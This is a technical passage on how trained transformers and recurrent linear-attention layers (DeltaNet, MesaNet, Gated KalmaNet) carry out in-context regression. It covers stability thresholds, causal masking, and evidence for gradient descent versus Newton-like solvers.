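
Each figure comes from 4,096 test prompts, so differences of less than a percentage point may be due to chance. Depth had its clearest effect at bandwidth 0.8, where the 8-layer network was too confident on long prompts and the 32-layer network was close to correct. Depth made little difference at bandwidth 0.4. The average similarity between two inputs at that bandwidth is only about 0.01, so even 1,024 examples overlap little and the system stays easy to solve.

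The trained networks needed far fewer layers than the worst case would require. At bandwidth 0.8, a prompt of 1,024 examples has a condition number of at least about 200, so guaranteeing an error of 1% with the best fixed step would take more than 470 layers. It probably helped that the trained networks used different steps and bandwidths in different layers, and that Gaussian-process outputs lie mostly along the eigenvectors that the iteration fits first. However, with 8-dimensional inputs, the 16-layer network did worse than shallower ones, which Kang and colleagues attribute to a probable training failure.

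Ordinary transformers show a similar relation between depth and prompt length. In Yan and colleagues' GPT-2-style networks, predictions took more layers to come close to exact ridge regression as prompts grew from 2 to 40 examples. Yan and colleagues also collected the network's predictions for 200 new queries at each layer and calculated the coefficients α that best reproduced them. These coefficients generally took more layers to become similar to the exact ridge coefficients when prompts were longer.

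Training included all of these prompt lengths, so the result is about depth and doesn't test stability on unfamiliar lengths. It matches only the direction of the theory's prediction, and any method that refines its answer gradually might also need more layers for a harder problem.

### Tables with thousands of rows

Prompt length matters in practice for prior-data fitted networks, which learn from synthetic datasets and then make predictions for a real dataset given as a prompt. The best-known family, TabPFN, works on tables. The labelled rows are the examples, and a row with a missing label is the query. Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, so users often supply more rows than the network was trained on. Kang and colleagues note that TabPFN's second version was trained on at most 2,048 rows but remains highly competitive with up to 10,000.

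Softmax normalisation is one possible explanation for this, since it keeps a fixed step size stable as rows are added. But Kang and colleagues mainly prove that suitable weights exist, and they stress that ordinary training may not find them. Tables also contain many kinds of relationship that a Gaussian process with one known kernel does not cover.

Depth in the TabPFN family has grown more slowly than the n log(1/ε) rule predicts. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second version handled tables of up to 10,000 rows, version 2.5 handled 100,000, and the third handles a million with at most 200 feature columns. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) counts 12 transformer layers in the second version and 24 in version 2.5, so depth doubled while the row limit grew tenfold. The third version also has 24 layers that compare rows. The architecture and training changed along with the depth, so these figures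 cannot isolate its effect, but useful predictions clearly don't require depth proportional to n.

Removing layers from trained networks is a more direct test. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced blocks of eight tabular models with a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). They measured AUROC, which for two classes is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Over 163 benchmark datasets, replacing half the blocks lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.002. The third version of TabPFN lost almost no AUROC even with one block left.

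This result may still be compatible with a solver that needs each of its steps, because the affine map could carry over part of what the missing blocks had computed. Cannistraci and Vogt fitted the map to the full model's internal states on each dataset. When they removed the same blocks without a map, most models fell to chance level. The loss from keeping a single block also tended to grow with dataset size, which is consistent with a greater need for depth on long prompts, but the correlation between dataset size and the change in AUROC was weak (−0.22).

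Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, found that the later layers of the third version still contribute. When they fitted a separate read-out to each layer, accuracy on 72 classification tasks rose from 82.2% near the start of the stack to 85.6% at the end. Queries in regions where the classes overlap gained more from the later layers than those in well-separated regions. Both studies cover only classification, where a rough prediction can be enough to pick the right class. Estimating a number and its uncertainty might require more steps.

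Gong and colleagues also found that performance fell on average when they replaced the different blocks with repeated copies of a single trained block, or changed the order of the blocks. These results count against the simplest version of the gradient descent account, in which every layer takes the same step. They do not rule out a solver whose steps differ from layer to layer, because repeating one of those steps can diverge even when the full sequence converges.

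## Causal attention and recurrent state updates

In the constructions so far, every example can attend to every other. Language models read from left to right, and their attention has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. With this mask, the update of example j's output slot becomes

r_j ← r_j − η Σ_{i≤j} k(x_i, x_j) r_i.

The sum now stops at j. This changes both the step sizes that work and the function that the layers converge to.

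### Why the threshold stops depending on prompt length

Sander and Peyré (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, study updates of this kind under the name causal kernel descent. For all the examples at once, the update is r_{l+1} = (I − ηM) r_l, where M is the kernel matrix K with every entry above the diagonal set to zero. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are the similarities k(x_j, x_j) of each example to itself. If all inputs have the same length, the inner-product and exponential kernels make these entries equal, and the updates converge for

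0 < η < 2/k(x, x).

This range is the same for two examples and for two thousand. Without the mask, the threshold 2/λ_max shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

In the two-example calculation, K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so the mask raises the threshold from 1.25 to 2. The table shows the prediction at the query.

| Layers | No mask, η = 1.5 | Causal, η = 1.5 | Causal, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
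| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.135 | −0.135 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.106 | 1.013 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.967 | 0.236 | 0.54 |
| 10 | −12.7 | 0.529 | 0.54 |

With η = 1, the causal updates stop after two layers. In general, the step η = 1/k(x, x) makes the diagonal of I − ηM zero. The first example's residual then vanishes after one layer. The second example's new residual depends only on the first example's residual, so it vanishes after two layers, and all residuals are zero after n layers.

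Neither column settles at 0.84375, the kernel interpolation prediction. Before turning to that, there is a second catch. For a symmetric matrix, eigenvalue factors between −1 and 1 make the overall size of the residuals shrink at every layer, but a triangular matrix gives no such guarantee. Take five examples with the same input and the same output, 1, and a query at that input. With η = 1 the layers do this:

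| Layers | Residuals of the five examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 | −5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, −1, −4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The answer is correct after five layers and badly wrong before that. With 20 such examples, the largest residual reaches 92,378 before everything cancels. This can happen even when the inputs are not identical. With 128 examples and a similarity of 0.27 between every pair, the average in one experiment by Kang and colleagues, the largest residual exceeds a trillion, and rounding errors would spoil the cancellation.

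A smaller step reduces the growth. In the five-example prompt, the last residual is 1 − 5η after the first layer, so its magnitude grows if η is above 0.4, the same threshold as without the mask. But the first example attends only to itself, so its residual shrinks slowly, by a factor of 1 − η per layer. With η = 0.2, about a third of it remains after five layers.

### An answer that depends on the order of the examples

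Once all the slots are zero, each example's slot certifies only that the function built from the examples up to that point fits it. Later examples can spoil the fit. Writing f_{j−1} for the function built from the first j − 1 examples, the coefficients of the bumps are

α_j = (y_j − f_{j−1}(x_j)) / k(x_j, x_j).

So the limit amounts to one pass through the prompt, in which each new example adds a bump just large enough to fit that example. In the two-example calculation, the coefficients are 1 and −0.6, and the query's prediction is 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54. At the first example's input, the final function gives 0.64 instead of 1. If the examples came in the opposite order, the query's prediction would be 0.9.

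Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, had derived this limit for linear attention. There the pass becomes

w ← w + (y_j − w·x_j) x_j / ‖x_j‖²,

which is online gradient descent, taking one step per example with step size 1/‖x_j‖². The η of the layers has dropped out. Among all weight vectors that fit example j exactly, the step moves to the one nearest the current w. Kaczmarz proposed this procedure in 1937 for solving linear systems one equation at a time.

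The geometry explains when the error goes away. Suppose there is no noise and the true function f lies in the kernel's function space. Each step removes from the error f_{j−1} − f its component along the bump k(·, x_j) and keeps the perpendicular remainder. Starting from zero, the error after n examples is

f_n − f = −P_n ⋯ P_2 P_1 f,

where P_j is the projection that removes the direction of the jth bump. A projection never lengthens anything, so the norm of the error cannot grow. The error at a particular query can. If f is the kernel interpolant in the two-example calculation, the norm of the error falls from 1.25 to 0.75 and then 0.45, while the error at the query goes from −0.84 to 0.06 and back to −0.30.

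Repeating the examples corrects this. If the prompt alternates between the two, the successive predictions are 0.9, 0.54, 0.864 and 0.734, converging to 0.84375. Successive layers gave the same predictions without the mask at η = 1, so here lengthening the prompt has the same effect as adding layers.

### Next-token prediction and softmax

Sander and Peyré work with sequences rather than separate examples. A hidden function f, new for each prompt, generates every token from the one before, x_{t+1} = f(x_t), and all tokens have length one. In their construction, a first layer copies each token's predecessor into it. Later layers then refine u_t, the prediction made at token t:

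u_t ← u_t + η ( Σ_{s<t} A_ts (x_{s+1} − u_s) − A_tt u_t ).

The last term has no target because token t cannot attend to x_{t+1}. For unnormalised attention, A_ts is k(x_s, x_t), and the limit is the one-pass prediction described above. Softmax divides each row by its sum over the tokens so far. The diagonal entries then lie between 0 and 1, and the first is 1 because the first token attends only to itself. The threshold is therefore 2 at every sequence length.

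Softmax does not alter the limit here. When the updates stop,

Σ_{s<t} k(x_s, x_t)(x_{s+1} − u_s) = k(x_t, x_t) u_t,

and the row sum has cancelled, much as it did when Kang and colleagues divided the ridge term by the same sum. It does slow things down. A diagonal entry at position t can be as small as 1/t, so with η = 1 part of the error may shrink by only a fraction 1/t per layer, and the exact finish after t layers is lost. Sander and Peyré conjecture that the error still vanishes if depth grows faster than prompt length.

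Even with unlimited depth, the one-pass prediction still has to approach the true next token as the sequence gets longer. Sander and Peyré prove that it does when f is a rotation or reflection, with either the inner-product or the exponential kernel, and when the sequence is periodic, with the exponential kernel. The periodic case is easy because each cycle repeats the same projections and shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. For rotations with the exponential kernel, the similarity between two tokens depends only on how far apart they are. Kwapień and Mycielski (2001) proved exactly which sequences of this kind make the product of projections vanish, and Sander and Peyré use Fourier analysis to show that rotations meet this condition.

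Convergence can still be slow when consecutive tokens are similar. In a plane, with the inner-product kernel and a rotation by an angle θ from each token to the next, each new token multiplies the remaining error by |cos θ|. A 90° rotation leaves no error after two pairs, but a 10° rotation removes only 1.5% of the remaining error per token, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 150 tokens.

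### Causal and prefix attention compared

Some language models use prefix attention, which lets prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions. For the linear construction, Ding and colleagues prove that prefix attention converges to ordinary least squares. They compared prefix and causal attention on noiseless linear prompts with 40 examples in 16 dimensions. As layers were added, the error at the query kept falling with prefix attention but levelled off above 0.1 with causal attention.

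The projections predict that plateau. An input in a random direction removes on average 1/16 of the squared error in w, so with Ding and colleagues' data the causal limit has an average error of (16/3)(15/16)^n. That is 0.40 for 40 examples, and it falls below 0.01 at 98. They report that it took more than 100 examples to get there, while least squares needs 16. Convergence was slower when they shifted the inputs away from zero, because the inputs then pointed in similar directions. With a shift of 3 in every coordinate, a typical input removes only about 1/450 of the error in a direction perpendicular to the shift.

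They argue that the causal limit may never become optimal, since online gradient descent generally needs a shrinking step size to converge. This holds when the outputs are noisy. On noiseless data with varied inputs, a constant step size does converge to the optimum, but slowly.

Do trained causal networks run into this limit? Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of data. The mean squared errors were:

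| Layers | Prefix attention | Causal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 0.0086 | 0.19 |
| Separate weights | 0.0025 | 0.016 |

Causal attention was worse both times, but both trained causal networks still had errors below the one-pass limit's 0.40, the second by a factor of 25. Garg and colleagues' causal network also did better than the one-pass limit, with an error of 0.0006 compared with the 0.13 that the limit would give. After Sander and Peyré fine-tuned a six-layer version of their construction, it was more accurate than the infinitely deep original on sequences longer than about 20 tokens.

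One way around it is available to any causal network. The trouble comes from storing the work in the examples' slots, where early examples never learn about later ones. The query's token sees the whole prompt. A network can leave the examples as they are and refine a vector q in the query's token instead:

q ← q + η ( x − λq − Σ_i x_i (x_i·q) ).

Each step is one linear attention read-out over the unchanged examples. At the end, Σ_i y_i (x_i·q) is the exact ridge prediction. But the earlier threshold applies again, because this iteration uses the full matrix Σ_i x_i x_i^T.

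The evidence from language models is less direct. Ding and colleagues pretrained decoder-only T5 models with causal or prefix attention and fine-tuned them on instructions. With five examples in the prompt, the largest prefix model scored 39.5% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, against 30.5% for the causal one. Prefix attention also lets a model read the question in both directions, so the gap may have nothing to do with regression. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that causal models are more sensitive to the order of the examples than prefix models are, and suggests that the mask is the cause. An order-dependent limit would produce this sensitivity, but so would many other consequences of the mask.

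### The delta rule: one update per token

Linear attention can also run as a recurrent network. For each token, the network adds the product v k^T to a matrix S of fast weights, where v is the token's value vector and k is its key vector (from here on, k does not denote a kernel). S has a fixed size, so the computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. But plain addition does not adjust for what S already holds, so if the same key-value pair arrives twice, the stored value doubles.

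The delta rule writes only the part that is missing. The squared error on the newest pair, ½‖Sk − v‖², has gradient (Sk − v)k^T with respect to S, so a gradient step of size β is

S ← S + β(v − Sk)k^T.

Multiplying the new S by k shows what has happened to the error on that pair:

v − S_new k = (1 − β‖k‖²)(v − S_old k).

The error on that pair shrinks when

0 < β‖k‖² < 2.

Outside this range, repeated writes to the same key diverge. The condition involves only the current key, so it doesn't depend on the length of the text. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) identifies this condition with the classical step-size condition for the learning rule of Widrow and Hoff (1960).

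When β‖k‖² = 1, the error on the newest pair becomes zero, and the update is one Kaczmarz projection. A single delta-rule layer with this step therefore computes in one pass what a causal stack of linear attention layers approaches as layers are added. Sander and Peyré suspect that recurrent networks would need more layers than transformers for their next-token task. But with the inner-product kernel, one delta-rule layer reproduces their limit exactly, provided each token also carries its predecessor. The exponential kernel differs because no finite matrix S can represent all of its functions.

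Schlag and colleagues applied the delta rule to linear transformers. The sequential updates made training slow until *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) reorganised them to process many tokens in parallel. The resulting model, DeltaNet, learns to choose β for each token. Its successor, Gated DeltaNet, also multiplies S by a learned factor before each write, so old content fades.

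*Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (Zou, Ren and Liu, 2026) replaces the learned β with a learned number between 0 and 1 divided by ‖k‖², which keeps every write inside the stable range. On a recall task, removing this division cut accuracy from 98% to almost zero. With 0.4 billion parameters and a billion training tokens, the model had a perplexity (a measure of next-word error; lower is better) of 8.09, against 8.50 for Gated DeltaNet. This perplexity gain is harder to interpret because *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) describes Gated DeltaNet's keys as already having length one, in which case the division would change almost nothing. The gain may come from how the baseline handled its keys.

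### When one pass is enough

If the keys are perpendicular to one another, writing along one doesn't affect the others, and a single pass with β‖k‖² = 1 stores every pair exactly. If keys overlap, a later write can change what an earlier key returns. The two-example calculation is equivalent to one with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), values 1 and 0, and a query (0.9, 0.075). The first write gives S = (1, 0). The second corrects an error of −0.6 and changes S to (0.64, −0.48), so the first key now returns 0.64 instead of 1. The exact solution for both pairs is S = (1, −0.75).

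To reach it, the second write has to go in a different direction. Let P be the inverse of Σ_i k_i k_i^T + λI over the earlier tokens. Tumma and colleagues show that if the rule writes along

Pk / (1 + k^T P k)

instead of βk, then S equals the ridge regression solution after every token. Statisticians have long known this method as recursive least squares. In the example, as λ goes to zero, the second write direction becomes (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to the first key. The update is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0, 1.25) = (1, −0.75), correct after one pass.

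Noise sets another limit on the ordinary delta rule. Take keys of length one in random directions, and outputs with noise of variance σ². After a long sequence, the expected squared error of the prediction, measured against the noiseless function, settles at

σ² β/(2 − β).

With β = 1, the remaining error equals σ² however long the text is, as if the rule had learned from a single noisy example. With β = 0.1, it is about σ²/19, but each token removes only a fifth as much of the initial error as with β = 1. With β = 1.9, near the stability limit, it is 19σ². Least squares keeps improving with more data because it fits all the examples together. A ridge term in the causal construction reduces the remaining error a little, since it shortens the full step from 1 to 1/(1 + λ).

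### MesaNet: solving the regression at every token

Recursive least squares needs P from the previous token before it can process the next one, so it runs inefficiently on modern hardware. An early "mesa layer" that worked this way trained about ten times more slowly than the alternatives at 400 million parameters. Its perplexity was also about 23% worse because it could not be trained with forgetting.

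Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, avoid the inverse by working on the query. Their layer keeps two matrices,

G ← γG + βvk^T and H ← γH + βkk^T,

where γ sets how fast old content fades and β how strongly to write. For each token with query vector q, the layer solves (H + Λ)q* = q, where Λ is a learned diagonal ridge term, and outputs Gq*. This is the regression solution for everything read so far, with recent tokens counting more.

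The layer solves the system by conjugate gradients, which set each step length from the current error, so the fixed-step threshold does not apply. On the two-example problem without a ridge term, the first step has length 0.70 and gives a prediction of 0.627. The second has length 2.24, far above the fixed-step threshold of 1.25, and gives the exact answer, 0.84375. The earlier two-layer schedule needed steps chosen for that prompt. The most computationally intensive part of each step is multiplying H by a vector, which has the same form as linear attention, so existing parallel code can do it.

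Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues compared billion-parameter models that were trained on 50 billion tokens and differed only in this layer. In-context recall is the average accuracy on tasks that require recalling facts stated in the prompt.

| Model | Average perplexity | In-context recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 40.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 39.5% |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 41.8% |

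MesaNet slightly outperformed the other recurrent layers and matched a standard transformer's average perplexity, but the transformer had higher recall, at 52.3%. Solving the regression exactly does not increase the number of associations a fixed-size matrix can store. The recurrent models did better than the transformer early in a text and worse later, with MesaNet keeping its advantage longest, beyond 512 tokens.

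A layer that runs k conjugate gradient steps needs roughly k times the arithmetic of linear attention. The models used 30 steps in training. Using fewer steps everywhere at test time hurt performance most on late tokens, whereas stopping each solve at a set accuracy took only about nine steps on average, with no loss in performance. The number of steps varied because some problems had higher condition numbers than others. In almost every layer, the condition number kept growing with the length of the text in one or two heads and stayed low in the rest, so a single step count for all heads either wastes computation or stops some of them too early.

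### Cheaper and more stable successors

Conjugate gradients can be inaccurate in low-precision arithmetic. Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, note that a solver's worst-case relative error is about the condition number times the machine precision. With MesaNet's condition numbers of up to 500 and the 16-bit format common in training, the error could reach about 3.5 times the size of the answer. In several settings, they could not train MesaNet with its public code without numerical failures. When they used conjugate gradients in a five-layer network, the training gradients differed from those of an exact solver by almost 100%.

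They replace it with the form of Chebyshev iteration that uses the two previous approximations, and they compute its eigenvalue range separately for each prompt. The Frobenius norm of H, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its largest eigenvalue, so it gives a safe upper bound. They also set the ridge parameter to this norm times a constant a, which keeps the condition number below (a + 1)/a for any text. The drawback is that the ridge term grows with H, even when the noise level doesn't justify a larger one.

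At 2.8 billion parameters, Gated KalmaNet averaged 58.9% on ten short-text tasks, compared with 57.0% for Gated DeltaNet and 63.9% for a transformer. On question answering and retrieval-based tasks with long documents of up to 128,000 tokens, it beat the other recurrent layers by a relative margin of at least 10%, but it fell behind some of them at recalling random strings from texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The researchers have since released models of 8 and 32 billion parameters that mix these layers with ordinary attention.

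To save time, Tumma and colleagues approximate the exact solution by keeping only the diagonal of H, which measures how much the keys have varied along each coordinate. They use a smoothed inverse of this diagonal to rescale the direction of each delta-rule write. The rescaling factors stay between 1/1.5 and 1.5, which is enough to keep the update stable. Training is about 10% slower than for plain Gated DeltaNet, but more than 20% faster than for MesaNet. In models with a billion parameters, the change raised the average score on retrieval tasks from 33.9% to 35.0% for Gated DeltaNet and from 34.6% to 34.9% for Kimi Delta Attention, a related model.

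## Gradient descent or Newton's method? What small trained transformers compute

MesaNet and Gated KalmaNet were designed to run a particular solver in each layer. With an ordinary transformer, researchers have to determine after training which procedure the weights implement. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* and identified Newton's method for inverting a matrix as another candidate besides gradient descent. Their networks converged about as fast as Newton's method, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match them.

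### Newton's iteration

The least-squares weights are S^-1 b, where S = Σ_i x_i x_i^T and b = Σ_i y_i x_i. (This S lacks the factor 1/n used earlier.) Newton's iteration improves an estimate M_k of the inverse using only multiplication and subtraction:

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k.

The weights after k iterations are w_k = M_k b. Multiplying out gives

I − M_{k+1} S = (I − M_k S)².

The error matrix I − M_k S is zero when M_k is the exact inverse of S, and each iteration of Newton's method squares it. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001, whereas gradient descent multiplies its error by the same factor at each step.

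If Newton's iteration starts from M_0 = αI and gradient descent uses steps of size α, then k Newton iterations give exactly the weights that gradient descent reaches after 2^k steps. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the remaining error is (1 − αλ)^(2^k) after k Newton iterations and (1 − αλ)^t after t gradient descent steps, so the two are equal when t = 2^k.

If two examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) and outputs 1 and 0.1, the correct weights are (1, 1). S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so its condition number κ is 100. With α = 1, both methods get the first weight right immediately. For the second weight, gradient descent gives 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.039 after one to four steps. Newton's iteration starts at 0.010 and gives 0.020, 0.039 and 0.077 in its next three steps.

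The table shows how many steps it takes to bring that weight within 1% of its correct value, for this system and for two others whose smaller eigenvalue is different. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S instead of the identity, which changes the error to (1 − αλ²)^(2^k).

| Condition number | Gradient descent | Newton from M_0 = I | Newton from M_0 = S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 6 | 9 |
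| 100 | 459 | 9 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 46,050 | 16 | 29 |

The best fixed step size would roughly halve the number of steps gradient descent needs, but that number would still grow in proportion to κ. In general, gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps to reach an error of ε, and Newton's iteration needs log κ + log log(1/ε). The conjugate gradient method needs at most about √κ log(1/ε) steps, and it solves any 2-by-2 system in two steps.

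Newton's iteration has a stability threshold too, but it applies only to the starting value. From M_0 = αI the condition is 0 < α < 2/λ_max, as for gradient descent. From M_0 = αS it is

0 < α < 2/λ_max².

In the example this limit is 2. With α = 2.1, the error in the first weight grows from 1.1 to 446 times the correct value in six iterations. With α exactly 2, the estimate of the first weight starts at 2, drops to 0 and stays there. Fu and colleagues give this borderline value as their starting point, so the method as written would never fit the direction with the largest eigenvalue, though any slightly smaller α works.

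### Matching layers to solver steps

Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network with 12 layers and 8 heads on Garg and colleagues' noiseless linear prompts, with up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. They fitted a separate read-out to each layer and looked for the solver step that best matched that layer's predictions, as in Yan and colleagues' kernel experiments.

They measured the match in two ways. First, they computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of errors as a prompt grows from 1 example to 40. Second, they found the weight vector that best reproduced a layer's predictions on many new queries and compared it with the solver's weights.

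By the error measure, layer 3 matched 2 Newton iterations, layer 4 matched 5, layer 5 matched 8, layer 7 matched 14 and layer 9 matched 20. Each additional layer therefore added about three iterations, until both the network and the solver had almost converged. Gradient descent needed about 50 steps to match layer 6, 200 for layer 7 and 900 for layer 9. The number of matching steps of BFGS, which estimates the inverse from successive gradients, also rose steadily with depth. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

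The gradient descent counts are high partly because the inputs in each prompt are less well conditioned than the distribution they are drawn from. The inputs vary equally in all directions on average, but a prompt of 40 examples in 20 dimensions has a condition number of around 34. With 20 examples, the condition number is typically in the thousands.

A test with worse conditioning gives stronger evidence. Half of the input directions had variance 100 and half had variance 1, and the directions were redrawn at random for every prompt, so no single preconditioner stored in the weights can correct for the difference. The trained network still matched about 21 Newton iterations by its last layers, as it had on the easier data, while gradient descent took about 2,000 steps. Even gradient descent with a Chebyshev step-size schedule would need more than three times as many layers to reduce the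 error by a factor of 1,000. So one plain gradient step per layer can't explain what these 12 layers do.

The result also held in networks with one head per layer or with 24 layers, and on slightly noisy data. By contrast, an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, trained on the same task predicted as well at its first layer as at its last. Its predictions most resembled those of online gradient descent.

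Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run Newton's iteration exactly. Each example's token stores x_i and M_k x_i. An attention layer uses the stored products as keys and values to form M_k S M_k x_i, and the rest of the layer completes the update. The construction replaces softmax with ReLU, and two heads with opposite signs cancel the ReLU's effect. The construction needs one layer per iteration and eight more for preparation and read-out, so 12 layers can run only four iterations. The trained network matched about 20 iterations, so it must work differently from this construction.

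### How the two accounts fit together

Much of the evidence for gradient descent comes from networks that can compute little else, such as a single linear attention layer. A stack of layers that leaves the inputs unchanged can multiply by S only once per layer, so 12 layers reach at most the eleventh power of S. Newton's method, starting from M_0 = αS, reaches the fifteenth power in three iterations.

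Layers that also transform the inputs are not subject to this limit. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that GD++, the combined procedure that von Oswald and colleagues found in their trained networks, needs only on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) layers with suitable settings, the same rate as Newton's method. GD++ is named for the gradient descent step it applies to the outputs, but it reaches this rate because it also transforms the inputs.

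In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) read such a procedure directly from trained weights. They trained linear-attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression. The matrices had condition numbers of about 1,000. After training, they removed small weights, grouped similar ones and checked that performance did not suffer. One head per layer was enough, and each layer could be described by three numbers.

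The extracted rule has two parts. With the example inputs as the columns of A, the query input as c, and ρ equal to 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, each layer computes

A ← A − ηρ AA^T A and c ← c − γρ AA^T c,

and updates the outputs in the same way. Training gave η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9. As in GD++, the update of A improves the conditioning from layer to layer. If ‖A‖ = 1, singular values of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.375 and 0.099, and their ratio falls from 5 to 3.8.

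The updates gradually shrink c from the query x toward zero. If the correct weights are w, the difference between the query's output slot and w·c stays the same at every layer. This difference starts at −w·x, so when c reaches zero, the slot holds the correct answer with its sign reversed. The step along the query is 1.9ρ, just below the stability threshold of 2ρ. Training fixed one ρ per layer for all prompts, based on the largest ‖A‖ that typically occurred in a batch.

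Lutz and colleagues identify their rule with GD++, although GD++ has one step size for inputs and another for outputs, while their rule has one for the examples and another for the query. Lutz and colleagues object to calling the rule gradient descent, because the network never stores a weight vector and the repeated conditioning of A resembles Newton's method. For these networks, the name matters less than the rule itself, which reproduced the state after each layer with a mean squared difference of at most about 0.0005 per entry.

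Linear attention can also run Newton's iteration itself. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) gives weights with which two linear attention layers perform one iteration for any matrix. A GPT-2-style network also has softmax and MLPs, so each of its layers can compute more than a low-degree polynomial. Three numbers per layer are not enough to describe its procedure, and the evidence that it uses Newton's method comes from comparing predictions.

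### Why similar predictions do not identify a solver

Gradient descent, conjugate gradients and Newton's iteration all converge to the same least-squares weights, so any network that solves the task will resemble the late steps of all three. At layer 12 of Fu and colleagues' main network, the best error similarity was 0.994 for both Newton's method and conjugate gradients, and 0.987 for gradient descent. When they compared weights instead, the similarity was slightly higher for gradient descent, at 0.978 against 0.974.

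Comparing errors is especially uninformative in late layers. When a prompt has fewer than 20 examples, no method can determine all 20 weights, and these solvers all end up with the same large errors. A converged solver's errors are close to zero on prompts with more than 20 examples, so the similarity mostly reflects the errors that all methods share on short prompts.

The middle layers have a related problem. On the badly conditioned data, the best match for layer 6 was 0.977 for Newton's method and 0.978 for gradient descent. Such close scores are unsurprising, because a Newton iterate can be identical to a much later gradient descent iterate. The methods differ in this experiment in how many steps they need to match each layer. That number measures the network's speed, but many procedures could be equally fast.

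Early layers could be more informative, but the published comparison of weights is coarse there, covering gradient descent only at 1 step and at multiples of 50. For layer 3, the similarity is 0.77 at both 1 and 50 steps, so the best match probably lies between them, and its similarity could be close to the 0.87 of Newton's method. In the comparison with conjugate gradients, the match with the last layers kept improving beyond 30 steps, although in exact arithmetic that method finishes within 20 steps on a 20-dimensional problem. The later steps mostly correct rounding errors, so they are weak evidence of how fast the network is.

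Yan and colleagues had the same difficulty with Gaussian kernels. In another version of their solver comparison, they added plain Richardson iteration to the four methods described earlier and compared the coefficients α instead of errors. The similarity to the best-matching step generally rose with depth for all five solvers, and the values were close together in the late layers.

Yan and colleagues conclude that this measure supports gradual refinement towards kernel ridge regression but cannot by itself identify the algorithm. Newton's method was not among the five, so their comparison does not test Fu and colleagues' account.

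The read-outs do not seem to produce the refinement. When Yan and colleagues replaced the trained network with a randomly initialised one, similarity to the exact coefficients stayed near zero at every layer, even after they retrained the read-outs. When they applied the trained network's own final read-out to the intermediate layers, the predictions were noisier, but similarity rose in much the same way.

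### Evidence that could separate the solvers

One could test which method a transformer uses by measuring how much of each eigenvector's component a layer has fitted. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of S is 1. After seven steps with η = 1, gradient descent has fitted 52% of the component with eigenvalue 0.1 and 19% of the one with eigenvalue 0.03. After six iterations from M_0 = S, Newton's method has fitted 47% and 6%. An average over all directions would hide this difference, which is in the directions with small eigenvalues. The test could not distinguish gradient descent from Newton's iteration started from a multiple of the identity, which follows the same path at a different speed.

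Changing activations partway through the network could reveal what its tokens store. If the tokens hold residuals, as in the gradient descent constructions, a change to one residual should permanently alter the prediction, because later layers will fit the changed value. If they hold coefficients alongside the original outputs, later layers should gradually undo a change to a coefficient. Newton's iteration should undo a small change to its estimate of the inverse much faster, because each step squares the error. The comparisons by Fu and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues use only the predictions read from each layer, so they don't test this.

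Prompts just beyond the stability threshold should also distinguish the solvers. Suppose each gradient step multiplies the error along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue by −1.1. Then 12 gradient steps triple that error, while six Newton iterations from the same start multiply it by 446. Conjugate gradients would still converge. Garg and colleagues tested inputs at three times the usual size, which makes every eigenvalue of S nine times larger and goes far past the threshold. Their network did badly but still beat always predicting zero. GPT-2 rescales its tokens inside every layer, which could prevent divergence or merely hide it, so smaller changes of scale would make a cleaner test.

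Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, pushed networks outside their training range in another way, by altering a few examples in a prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction. If two networks use the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should also work on the other. Attacks calculated for a single gradient step made GPT-2-style networks of every depth less accurate but did not produce the chosen prediction. This rules out a single gradient step, which the networks' accuracy had already made implausible, but not gradient descent with many steps.

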